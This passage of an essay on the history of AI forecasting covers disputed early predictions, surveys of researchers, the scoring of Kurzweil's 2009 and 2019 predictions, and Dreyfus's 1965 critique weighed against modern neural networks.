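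Some points favor Darrach. He wrote that he had checked the timetable with other researchers, many of whom thought it wishful and asked for 15 years instead. If he invented the quotations, he would have had to invent those conversations too. Raphael's phrase "out of context" leaves open the possibility that Minsky said something similar as a joke or as a best case. The people who denied the quotations also had a reason to do so, since the article embarrassed them. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, so it is unclear exactly what Minsky denied.

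Still, the quotation is too doubtful to count as Minsky's forecast. He objected to it at once, and an article with so many errors is poor evidence of his exact words. Three to eight years is also much shorter than the "generation" he had allowed three years earlier.

### How many researchers agreed

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth proposers, was more cautious. He told the 1961 panel about a chart on which his friend Ed Moore had arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled the brain. Moore had placed Shannon slightly towards the believers' end. But Shannon thought that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might need a different type of computer from any that then existed. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. Pierce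 was more sceptical than Shannon. When McCarthy called Pierce's general picture of the field almost completely false, Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted".

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the "distant future", but he expected people and computers to work together for a long time first. The Air Force's estimate implied that this period would last 15 years, though he added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He was more definite about computer networks. He expected that within 10 or 15 years, centres would do the work of libraries and be connected by wire to one another and to individual users, a fairly accurate description of what engineers later built. This was easier to forecast because engineers were already developing the time-sharing systems such centres needed.

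McCarthy became famous for an even wider range. In 1977 he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and that it would take "five to 500 years". That range runs from 1982 to 2477, so almost nothing could prove it wrong. It does show that he thought AI lacked ideas, which nobody can schedule. He had probably been more hopeful earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Minsky later said that he too had held the cautious view around 1970, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him endorsing it dates from 1981.

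A survey gives better evidence than these scattered remarks, because it includes people who would not have volunteered a forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) counts 19 surveys on human-level AI, the first from 1972. In that one, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence:

- 27% said within 20 years.
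- 32% said in 20 to 50 years.
- 42% said in more than 50 years.

So nearly three in four thought it would take longer than the 20 years Simon had allowed in 1960. The first group's deadline passed in 1992 and the second group's in 2022 without such a computer, so more than half of the respondents were too optimistic. But the survey came at the end of the period of high hopes, and the same people might have given earlier dates in 1962. The organisers also don't seem to have asked respondents how confident they were.

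### Ninety-five dated forecasts

For the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the online literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. To compare these, Armstrong reduced each to a single year, which he explains in *AI timeline prediction data* was either a date the forecaster had named or the midpoint of a range. He read extracts of the papers to decide whether a phrase such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date. A forecast made in 2000 with that phrase counts as 2015 if it meant a range and 2030 if it meant an end date. The list includes a forecast of his own from 2007, which put AI in 2207 and which he no longer stands by.

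Armstrong and colleagues found no sign that the forecasts were converging. Even excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years. Over a third of the forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away, and those whose dates had already passed showed the same pattern. If people in different decades keep predicting AI in about twenty years, their forecasts depend more on when they are made than on what the forecasters know about AI.

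They also reported that the forecasts of experts looked the same as everyone else's, a claim that many people have taken as proof that AI researchers know nothing special about the subject. It rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the data did not divide people into experts and non-experts at all. The analysts had misread a column that recorded how each person had reached the prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Kurzweil, Good and Moravec all appeared on both sides of the comparison. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was among the experts. Armstrong and his co-author Kaj Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups:

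| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

For forecasts made since 2000, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers, but the groups include only 13 and 16 people, respectively. Neither date has passed, so these figures cannot show which group forecasts better.

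Forecasts of human-level AI may reflect who chooses to work in the field. Someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to work on it, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* estimates that this selection makes experts underestimate the remaining time, probably by decades. People also choose whether to make their forecasts public. When AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people, the surveys gave dates up to about a decade later.

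Muehlhauser objects that the collection is too narrow to support strong conclusions. He used AI Impacts' edited version, which had 65 forecasts after duplicates, survey summaries and entries not about general AI were removed. He sorted them into 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, 23 from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These numbers add up to 75, not 65. The 29 is probably a mistake for 19, because he also says the first three categories make up about 70% of the total, and their sum, 46, is 71% of 65.

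His objection holds with either figure. MIRI paid for the search and created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and Yudkowsky, one of the 1990s futurists, co-founded it. People with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* cites a count of around 1,300 public predictions by 2018, twenty times as many as the 65.

The data support the impression that the first forecasters were unusually hopeful. All six forecasts from before 1980 predicted a shorter wait for AI than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (½)⁶, or 1.6%. But this calculation treats the forecasts as independent, and most of these forecasters belonged to one small circle and read one another's work. The data count more clearly against the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea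 that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. If the law held, older forecasters would predict a shorter wait than younger ones, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Muehlhauser notes that only three of the individual forecasts came out between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computer power to the point where a machine might match the brain. Kurzweil, who had long experience with speech and text recognition, made this method famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he based it on a "law of accelerating returns", the idea that change feeds on itself in the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing.

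The law predicts faster growth than an ordinary exponential. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in one decade and about 1,000-fold in two. In Kurzweil's version, the doubling time also shrinks. If it fell to one year in the second decade, computing power would grow about 1,000-fold in that decade alone and about 33,000-fold over both. A small change in the assumed acceleration therefore moves the predicted dates a great deal.

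Armstrong and colleagues tested Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. A meteor impact or a nearby burst of gamma rays could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a second and worse Black Death might have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. If the law fixes the pace of evolution and history, none of these events could have changed that pace, and most of what biologists and historians believe about chance events is wrong. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the law is almost certainly false as a general theory.

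They think the part about computing holds up much better. It is hard to imagine the past fifty years with technological civilisation intact but no exponential growth in computing, perhaps because so many companies were competing to produce it. This is some reason to think the trend was no accident, but even a trend that would have survived every imagined change to its past can still end. The software engineer Dan Luu, in a 2022 essay on futurists' predictions, recalls that when Kurzweil was writing, chip engineers already expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and undergraduates were learning this in class. Luu thinks Kurzweil missed it because he looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the engineering behind it.

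A forecast of AI must also assume how much computing power is enough. Even if computing power grew as predicted for decades, engineers might still not know how to program the resulting machine.

### Scoring his predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains predictions for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Such a long list from one person, some of whose dates have passed, is rare in this field. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, 18 people offered to help and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different random order and could count a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They made 531 assessments, almost a third of them by one volunteer who graded every statement, but giving each volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result.

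A later group of volunteers graded 105 statements about 2019. The percentages for that year come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Could not decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

The share of true or weakly true verdicts fell from 42% for predictions ten years ahead to 24% for those twenty years ahead. Some of the worst failures concerned virtual reality. Kurzweil had written that by 2019 phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images good enough to fool people into thinking the caller was in the room.

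Kurzweil's own figures are far higher. Reviews he commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct in one count and 127 of 147 in another. Luu explains that the second score, 86%, includes 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones that were off by a year or two. Luu checked a Wikipedia list of predictions that an article had cited to support the 86%, and judged 7% of them accurate. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, a separate group of volunteers, who graded the 2009 predictions but not in random order, arrived at 30%.

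Vague wording explains part of the gap. A reader commenting on the results suspected that Kurzweil calls a technology "common" once people can buy it, even if it is expensive and few people do. Most readers would take "common" to mean that many people have it. The score also depends on how the text is divided into separate predictions. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a strict grader counts four failures, while Kurzweil might count one.

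A good score is also hard to define. Armstrong and colleagues call 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific, but they admit that this is a subjective impression. One volunteer cited a prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a wrong idea about roads scored 50%. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers had to ignore how trivial a prediction was, so "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success.

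Suppose one forecaster gets 57 of 60 safe predictions right but only 3 of 40 bold ones, for a total of 60%. Another makes only the 40 bold predictions and gets 12 right, or 30%. The second forecaster has half the score but four times as many correct bold predictions, which are the more valuable kind. In a real case from Luu's essay, the economist Bryan Caplan has a perfect record, mostly because he makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who have made rash ones. Without a comparison between Kurzweil and other people answering the same questions in 1999, neither 42% nor 24% measures his foresight.

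Kurzweil's defenders often say that he is right about what will happen and only a few years early, and some of his predictions fit that description. A commenter on the 2009 results, writing around 2020, pointed out that several of the software predictions for 2019, such as translation apps for ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. But by Kurzweil's own account, timing is the main purpose of his forecasting. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says in his talks that he began to study rates of change because technology businesses often build what they intended but fail by releasing it at the wrong time.

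Kurzweil's best-known predictions are human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, in his broad sense, in 2045. Both are still open. Journalists sometimes confuse them, as in a headline quoted by Luu in which the singularity arrives by 2029. Kurzweil's record gives little reason to rely on either date, since his forecasts were much less accurate twenty years ahead than ten. But that is no strong reason to rule them out, because human-level AI could arrive even if most of his predictions about virtual reality and medicine fail.

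Kurzweil has already postponed one of his medical predictions. In 2001 he wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. A person's expected remaining life would then grow instead of shrinking. Luu puts the gain at the time at about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved his predicted date from 2011 to 2029.

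### Forecasts that were too late

Kurzweil has also predicted an advance too late. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* recalls that in the 1980s Kurzweil predicted a computer would beat the human chess champion in 1998, a year after Deep Blue did. Shannon warned in 1963 that prophecies about technology are usually too conservative, because people extend the past in a straight line while science tends to grow exponentially.

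AI researchers have recently revised their forecasts in this direction. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 of them when unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task, assuming that science continues undisrupted. The combined estimate gave a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. If the new date is about right, the old one was far too late. But this revision is weaker evidence than a scored forecast, because the researchers might have overreacted to a year of striking results.

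Forecasts can test sceptics as well as optimists. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Predictions Scorecard*, began a list of predictions that he scores himself. He marks each development "by" a certain date, "no earlier than" a certain date, or not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. A "no earlier than" forecast fails if the development comes early, just as a "by" forecast fails if it comes late. When Brooks gives both dates for one development, he can be wrong because it comes too early or too late. But a "no earlier than" forecast is easy to get right when the date is close, because "no earlier than 2019" required only that the development not happen in 2018.

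A precise date doesn't help if readers disagree about what a forecast predicts. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list compiled by jessicata, includes a forecast for late 2026 or early 2027 that compares AI with Nobel prizewinners. A commenter complained that it sounds like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries, which take years of work, when the forecasters meant only tasks that a prizewinner could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks. The forecast is due soon, and AI systems could easily manage those tasks by then without making Nobel-level discoveries.

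## Dreyfus's critique and the explanations of why early forecasts failed

Muehlhauser thinks the most substantive critique of the early years came from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND, and according to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Dreyfus through him to evaluate Newell and Simon's research. Dreyfus gave an informal talk there in August 1964 and turned it into a RAND paper published in December 1965.

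In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt, and this success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold with methods that could not do it. Dreyfus thought AI researchers had also mistaken a real but limited success for the start of a much larger one.

### Early success, then stalling

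Dreyfus looked at games, problem-solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found the same sequence in all of them except pattern recognition, which had no easy early success. Researchers quickly got a program to do simple tasks, or to do hard tasks badly, and announced that much more would follow, but then progress slowed.

Translation is Dreyfus's clearest case. In 1954 Anthony Oettinger produced the first mechanical dictionary, which replaced words one by one. Over the next ten years, five government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. By 1963 Oettinger called the outlook for fully automatic, high-quality translation "grim", and his Harvard laboratory had dropped Russian to work on English syntax. The year after Dreyfus's paper, an advisory committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text or was likely to soon. The US government then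 cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

Forecasts for print-reading machines slipped similarly. In August 1957 one researcher expected a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimates were that a reliable, versatile reader was five years away. In 1963 Oettinger expected these machines to handle only very uniform material, such as typewritten pages, for the foreseeable future.

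Dreyfus also checked some of the reported successes. A reviewer had praised a geometry program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. The program's author had also predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but this did not happen. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems, but a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. This was awkward for Simon, who believed that heuristics were the core of human problem-solving.

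Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote the main hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He denied that the field had stalled, comparing it to aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers who later worked on supersonic airliners solved specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. Someone who counted only finished aeroplanes would mistake this specialisation for stagnation. Papert also complained that Dreyfus gave no way of measuring progress and relied on old papers from anthologies.

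The complaint about measurement is fair. But the comparison with aviation does not fit translation, because the researchers themselves had concluded that their methods were not working.

### Attention, relevance and context

Dreyfus's explanation was that people avoid the difficulties that stopped the programs, because they do not think in the way the programs worked.

Dreyfus's first example comes from a chess player whom Simon had asked to think aloud. The player notices that a rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus called the first stage "zeroing in" and the second, which a computer can do, "counting out". Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could not have found the rook by consciously checking everything. They supposed that the rest of the search was unconscious.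 Dreyfus asked why a player with a fast unconscious search would switch to a slow conscious one halfway through. He thought that information from the whole board affects where a player looks, even though the player does not consider each detail separately. Following the psychologist William James, he called this awareness at the "fringes of consciousness".

Another difficulty was deciding what matters. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program that planned proofs in logic by solving a simplified problem without the minor details, then using that solution as a guide. To make this work, they sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before they wrote the program. Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight, and people had done it. If programmers wanted a program to do the sorting, they would need to tell it what was essential for that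 task, and so on without end.

Dreyfus took his best example of ambiguity from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a translation researcher who had become a sceptic. In the example, Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen, but neither grammar nor a dictionary supplies that fact. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a computer an encyclopedia of everything people know, and Dreyfus added that a computer with such an encyclopedia would still have to search it for the one relevant fact.

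Context also affects how precise a meaning has to be. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, who may be a mile away. People settle the meaning only as far as they need to. Programs of the time needed exact definitions, and each definition used other words that also needed defining.

Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's paper to be poor but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that many later accounts misrepresent the paper. Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's work very prescient. They write that the experts at Dartmouth should, by every reasonable test, have been more reliable than Dreyfus, an outsider, but were less reliable.

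Dreyfus named relevance and context as the obstacles, and programmers who wrote rules by hand struggled with both for decades. By comparison, he deserves only modest credit for being right about Simon's deadlines, since anyone who answered "no" to every forecast would have been right about them too.

Papert's best point against these arguments is that people's impressions of how they think don't show how a machine must work to get the same result, and may not even show how their own brains work. Dreyfus partly accepted this, writing that nothing in his discussion of human thinking ruled out digital computers processing the same information "in their own way". His case against Simon's theory of the mind was therefore stronger than his case against AI.

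### The first-step fallacy

A well-known collection of AI papers defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

This mistake later became known as the first-step fallacy, a name that Dreyfus did not use in 1965. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes uses it for the belief that, once a simple system works, researchers are on their way to a machine with practical intelligence. A first step can lead further if the method keeps working as the problem gets bigger. Like a person climbing a tree, a rocket that rises one kilometre has covered only a tiny part of the distance to the moon, but engineers can build bigger rockets of the same kind, while nobody can grow a tree that reaches the moon.

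In 1965 nobody knew whether AI's methods were incapable of producing human-level intelligence or just needed more powerful computers. Slow progress was evidence that the methods were inadequate, but it was also what one would expect if the computers were too weak. Papert complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

### Where Dreyfus put the limit

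Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas:

- Association without meaning, such as memorising nonsense syllables or translating word for word. Digital computers could do this.
- Simple formal tasks, such as checkers and elementary logic. They could do these too.
- Complex formal tasks, such as chess, Go and harder mathematics. They could do these only to a small extent.
- Everyday tasks without strict rules, such as using a natural language or recognising varied and distorted patterns. These were beyond them.

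Dreyfus concluded that significant progress on complex formal tasks and everyday tasks would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. About three-quarters of the way through the paper, he wrote that the boundary "may be near". By the end he wrote that it "is near", though he had added no evidence about how near it was. He recommended that people and digital computers work together until the new computers arrived.

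This was his largest error. Digital computers now beat every human at chess and Go, and they translate ordinary text well enough for everyday use. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus by arguing that he often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the time. On that reading, much of the argument holds, but the conclusion still fails because Dreyfus said that people would need different machines, not just different programs.

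Dreyfus considered one alternative to symbolic methods, in which a digital computer would solve the equations that describe the brain. He granted that this was possible in principle but rejected it as impractical, because nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. He also mentioned programs that learned, including one that generated its own tests for telling patterns apart but recognised only five letters. He thought researchers could not use learning to get around the problem, because learning a language already required the human abilities that computers lacked.

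Dreyfus's argument about horse racing shows another weakness in his critique. Someone placing a bet may need to know that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. Such facts are endless, so a machine that checked them all would never finish, and one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Papert answered that any person will also sometimes do worse than another. The argument shows that machines cannot be infallible, but nobody had claimed they could be. It also raises the question of how people find the relevant facts so quickly, which Papert's answer does not settle.

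Dreyfus cited Shannon as the only researcher who saw the full problem. In 1961 Shannon had said that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate the brain exactly, but that the imitation would probably be very slow and that nobody had the complete description it required. He also noted that the computers of the day did one small operation at a time and usually failed if one connection was wrong, whereas much of a brain was active at once and it kept working with many faulty parts. He suggested that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer", in which groups of components, but no single component, would have a job that anyone could easily describe.

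Shannon suggested that a new kind of machine might be needed, and Dreyfus treated this as a certainty. Shannon's description fits the organisation of modern neural networks quite well, since they spread each function over many components. But they run on digital chips, so the new kind of machine turned out to be mainly a new kind of program.

Dreyfus expanded the critique into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. He attributed the field's optimism to four assumptions: that the brain works like a set of digital switches, that the mind follows rules as a program does, that all knowledge can be put into formal rules, and that the world consists of separate facts. He also argued that intelligence depends on having a body with needs, an idea he had mentioned in 1965 but not defended. Designers of learned networks don't need the assumptions about rules and separate facts, because nobody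 has to write down the rules or list the facts.

### What he said about chess

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to MacHack VI, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Writers often present the loss as refuting a forecast. According to *MacHack Attack*, an article on a chess website, Dreyfus had asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, reports that he believed a computer could not beat a human, even a child.

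The 1965 paper does not contain this claim. Dreyfus reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. He also wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess." A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game he lost with part of that sentence as its only comment, and he protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

The sentence is in the present tense, but it may have been false when he wrote it. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* states that by 1962 a program by Alan Kotok and four other MIT students could beat amateurs. "Amateur" covers everyone from a beginner to a strong club player, so the two claims may not conflict.

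Dreyfus did make a different prediction about chess. He listed it among the tasks in which digital computers would make no significant progress. Papert, who had arranged the 1967 game, argued that if Greenblatt's program counted as significant progress, Dreyfus was wrong. If it did not, "significant" must mean something like winning the world championship, which would put the limit far above the programs of 1965.

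The game was weak evidence about computers in general. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur, and CASTAC reports Greenblatt's remark that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player. The US Chess Federation gave the program a provisional rating of 1338 in mid-1967 and 1493 later, compared with 2163 for one of its human opponents. Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov thirty years later was a much clearer refutation of the prediction Dreyfus had actually made.

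### Combinatorial explosion

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill surveyed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He was disappointed by the results and gave one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. As a problem gets larger, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that a method that works on small problems becomes useless on large ones. The British government used his survey as a basis for ending support for AI research at all but two universities.

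Chess shows how fast the numbers grow. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. After one move by each side, there are 35 × 35 = 1,225 possible lines of play. After five moves by each side, there are 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. A computer that examines 1,000 positions a second would need about 87,000 years to look at the final position of every line.

Each extra half-move multiplies the work by 35, so a computer that is 1,000 times faster can look only about two half-moves further ahead in the same time. Programs do much better if they skip most of the lines, either by considering only a few plausible moves each turn or by using the alpha-beta algorithm. The table shows how long it takes to search ten half-moves ahead with each method. The faster speed is roughly that of Deep Blue in 1997.

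| Method | Lines examined | At 1,000 positions a second | At 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every legal move | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 87,000 years | 160 days |
| Seven plausible moves a turn | 280 million | 3.3 days | 1.4 seconds |
| Alpha-beta, at its best | 105 million | 29 hours | Half a second |

The alpha-beta figure assumes that the program always examines the best move first, which real programs only approximate. Alpha-beta skips only lines that cannot affect the choice of move, so it loses nothing. Considering only seven plausible moves is riskier, since the best move may not be among them. Dreyfus objected that heuristics either excluded good moves or left too many to examine.

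Papert estimated that a player in checkers has about seven legal moves on average. He used such figures to argue that chess and checkers differ only in size, whereas Dreyfus had put them in different areas. In practice the difference in size is enormous, but a programmer can reduce it.

### Four other explanations

In a 1976 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that his colleagues misled themselves by naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that. He thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been a better one.

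Hans Moravec thought researchers had misjudged which tasks were difficult. In *Mind Children* (1988) he noted that it was comparatively easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People find seeing easy because a large part of the brain processes vision without their noticing, so they underestimate how difficult it is and overestimate how much of intelligence a chess program has captured.

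Moravec also believed that AI programs had too little computing power. In a 1998 article, he estimated that the power available to a single AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990. Computers improved greatly in those years, but researchers used the gains to buy cheaper machines and more of them.

The remaining explanation is that programmers wrote rules for tasks the machine needed to learn. Bar-Hillel said around 1960 that machines that couldn't learn in a sophisticated sense would never consistently produce good translations. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser made a similar point about pattern recognition. Programmers had to choose the features that every program of the time looked for, such as the strokes that distinguish one letter from another, because no program could invent its own.

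These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What one should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Combinatorial explosion | Programs handle small problems and fail on larger ones of the same kind; faster computers help little without a better way to skip possibilities |
| Misleading names | Claims shrink when someone describes exactly what the program does |
| Misjudged difficulty | Machines do well at chess and written tests long before they can tidy a room |
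| Too little computing power | Methods that researchers already know begin to work on faster computers |
| Handwritten rules | Systems of rules stall even on fast computers, and systems that learn from examples overtake them |

Unlike the other explanations, McDermott's is more about the forecasters than the machines. It can explain why people expected success too soon, but not why it was hard to achieve.

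### What learned networks show

A neural network is a program with many adjustable values. During training, the computer changes these values little by little until the network's answers match the examples, so nobody writes rules for recognising a cat or translating a sentence.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a contest in recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. Its designers, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, used methods that were mostly more than twenty years old, but they had graphics chips and 1.2 million labelled photographs. The network also found its own features, which Selfridge and Neisser had said no program could do. The result fits both the explanation that early researchers lacked computing power and the explanation that they were wrong to rely on handwritten rules.

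Other cases help separate these two explanations. Deep Blue relied mainly on search and on chess knowledge that people had put in, so a faster computer was enough for chess. Faster computers were not enough to give Cyc common sense. Douglas Lenat began that project in 1984 to write down everyday knowledge as formal statements. His team wrote millions of them over the following decades, while computers became vastly faster, but the system still did not come close to a person's general understanding. Language models that learned from text later overtook it in conversation and translation.

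But learning would not have been enough for the researchers of the 1960s either. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The IBM 704, which Minsky thought might be as intelligent as a person in some areas, did about 12,000 a second, so it would have needed more than 800 billion years. There was also not enough digital text. A researcher in 1965 who knew exactly how to design GPT-3 still could not have built it, so computing power and learning together explain the failures better than either does alone.

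The climate of opinion also hindered research. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book that proved some limits of simple neural networks. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural network research then fell to almost nothing. Papert had criticised Dreyfus for treating one method's failure as proof that no method could work. Funders seem to have drawn a similar conclusion from Papert's own book, although it did not claim that much.

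The combinatorial explosion is a mathematical fact, but learned networks show that it need not stop progress. In 2018 AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, examined about 60,000 chess positions a second and beat a program that examined about 60 million. AlphaZero used its network to choose which moves to examine. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network that chooses a move without looking ahead. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

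This partly supports what Dreyfus wrote about chess, since something like zeroing in is possible without counting out and is very useful. But he had said that digital computers could not do it. The 2024 network also learned from positions that a conventional program had evaluated by searching, so its judgement still depended on counting out during training.

Networks have made similar progress with ambiguity. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" refers to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. Levesque meant the test to require the same kind of everyday knowledge as Bar-Hillel's "pen" example. By 2019 several language models had scored over 90%, as Kocijan and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023).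 They doubt that the scores prove common sense, since a model can pick up patterns in the wording. But Bar-Hillel's stronger claim, that no imaginable program could work out the meaning of "pen", has failed.

The evidence on Moravec's paradox is mixed. Machines played chess well before they could recognise objects, as Moravec would have expected. But they also learned to recognise objects in photographs well before they could hold an open-ended conversation, which is the order in which children learn to see and speak, and the reverse of what he would have expected. Movement fits his account best. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, but said that they still made frequent mistakes. One possible reason is that robots have far less recorded experience to learn from than language models do, which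 would make the shortage of data as important as how long ago the skill evolved.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell brought several of these diagnoses together in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argued that researchers were still making four mistakes:

- They treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence.
- They assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and that what is hard for people is hard for machines.
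- They use words such as "understand" and "learn" for programs that do something much more limited.
- They assume that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body.

Results since then have weakened her case most on narrow tasks. Language models begin with one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, but larger models with further training can also translate, write software and answer questions about photographs. In July 2025 experimental language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Progress on a narrow task did lead to much broader abilities in this case, but that does not show that the same approach leads to human-level AI. Nguyen's example of systems that could do research-level mathematics but misjudged which of two decimals was larger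 shows that an impressive result on one task does not guarantee competence on related ones.

The same results count against the view that a machine needs a body to do intellectual work. A model trained mostly on text can do a good deal of mathematics without one. A defender of Mitchell could reply that people with bodies wrote the text, so the model draws on what they learned from the world. This may be true, but it would mean that a machine can acquire such knowledge second-hand. Mitchell's argument is much stronger for manual work, where reading is a poor substitute for practice.

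Her warning about easy and hard tasks still holds in part. For example, an AI system can win a mathematics medal while a robot struggles in an unfamiliar kitchen. But machines can now hold an ordinary conversation and recognise a face, which were once standard examples of things that people find easy and machines cannot do.

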